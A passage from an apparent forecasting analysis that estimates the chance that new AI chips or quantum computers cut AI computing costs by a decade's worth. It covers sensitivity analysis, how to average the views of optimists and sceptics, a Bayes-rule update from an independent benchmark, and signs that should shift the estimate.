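For the new chip, the size of the gain matters most. If the optimist accepts the sceptic's 2% for the gain and changes nothing else, the total falls from 7.7% to 0.6%. Accepting the sceptic's figure for volume instead reduces it to 1.5%, and accepting either of the other two figures reduces it to 2.9%. For quantum computers, the most important input is whether AI can use the gain, where the optimist's and sceptic's figures differ by a factor of 50.

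Someone who thinks the sceptic and the optimist are equally likely to be right about the new chip should average their overall estimates, which gives 3.9%. Averaging each input first and then multiplying gives about 1.2%, because this method leaves out the possibility that one of them is right about everything. Several designs are in development, so the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than for any single chip, but not several times higher, because most of them face the same obstacles in memory and software.

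The forecast can depend as much on the metric as on the technology. If the metric were energy use in small devices that serve one person, an optimist might raise the chance of a ten-year gain to 60%, which would bring the total to 19%. But such a jump would do little to reduce the cost of training or running AI in data centres.

### Events that should change the estimate

The most informative event for a new chip would be an independent test of a complete system that runs a current large model at the same quality as the latest GPUs and includes the price. Suppose a chip that will eventually be ten years ahead is ten times as likely as one that won't to show a tenfold cost advantage in such a test. By Bayes' rule, that result should raise the sceptic's estimate of the chance of a ten-year gain from 2% to 17%, and the optimist's from 24% to 76%. A result from a simulation, or from one part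 of the chip, should change both estimates much less.

To estimate the first input, forecasters should watch for a spiking or analog chip that runs a model with billions of weights, and for a quantum computer that completes a program with millions of error-corrected Toffoli gates. They should lower the quantum estimate if the machines planned for 2029 are repeatedly delayed.

The estimate for AI use should rise if a leading developer begins serving customers on the new hardware, or if someone proves that quantum computers can train neural networks much faster, even counting the time needed to load the data. It should fall if developers keep changing their models in ways that only GPUs handle well. Factory construction and large advance orders are the best signs of volume production. For a chip that needs a new factory, these signs should appear about two years before the chip can affect the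 supply of computation.
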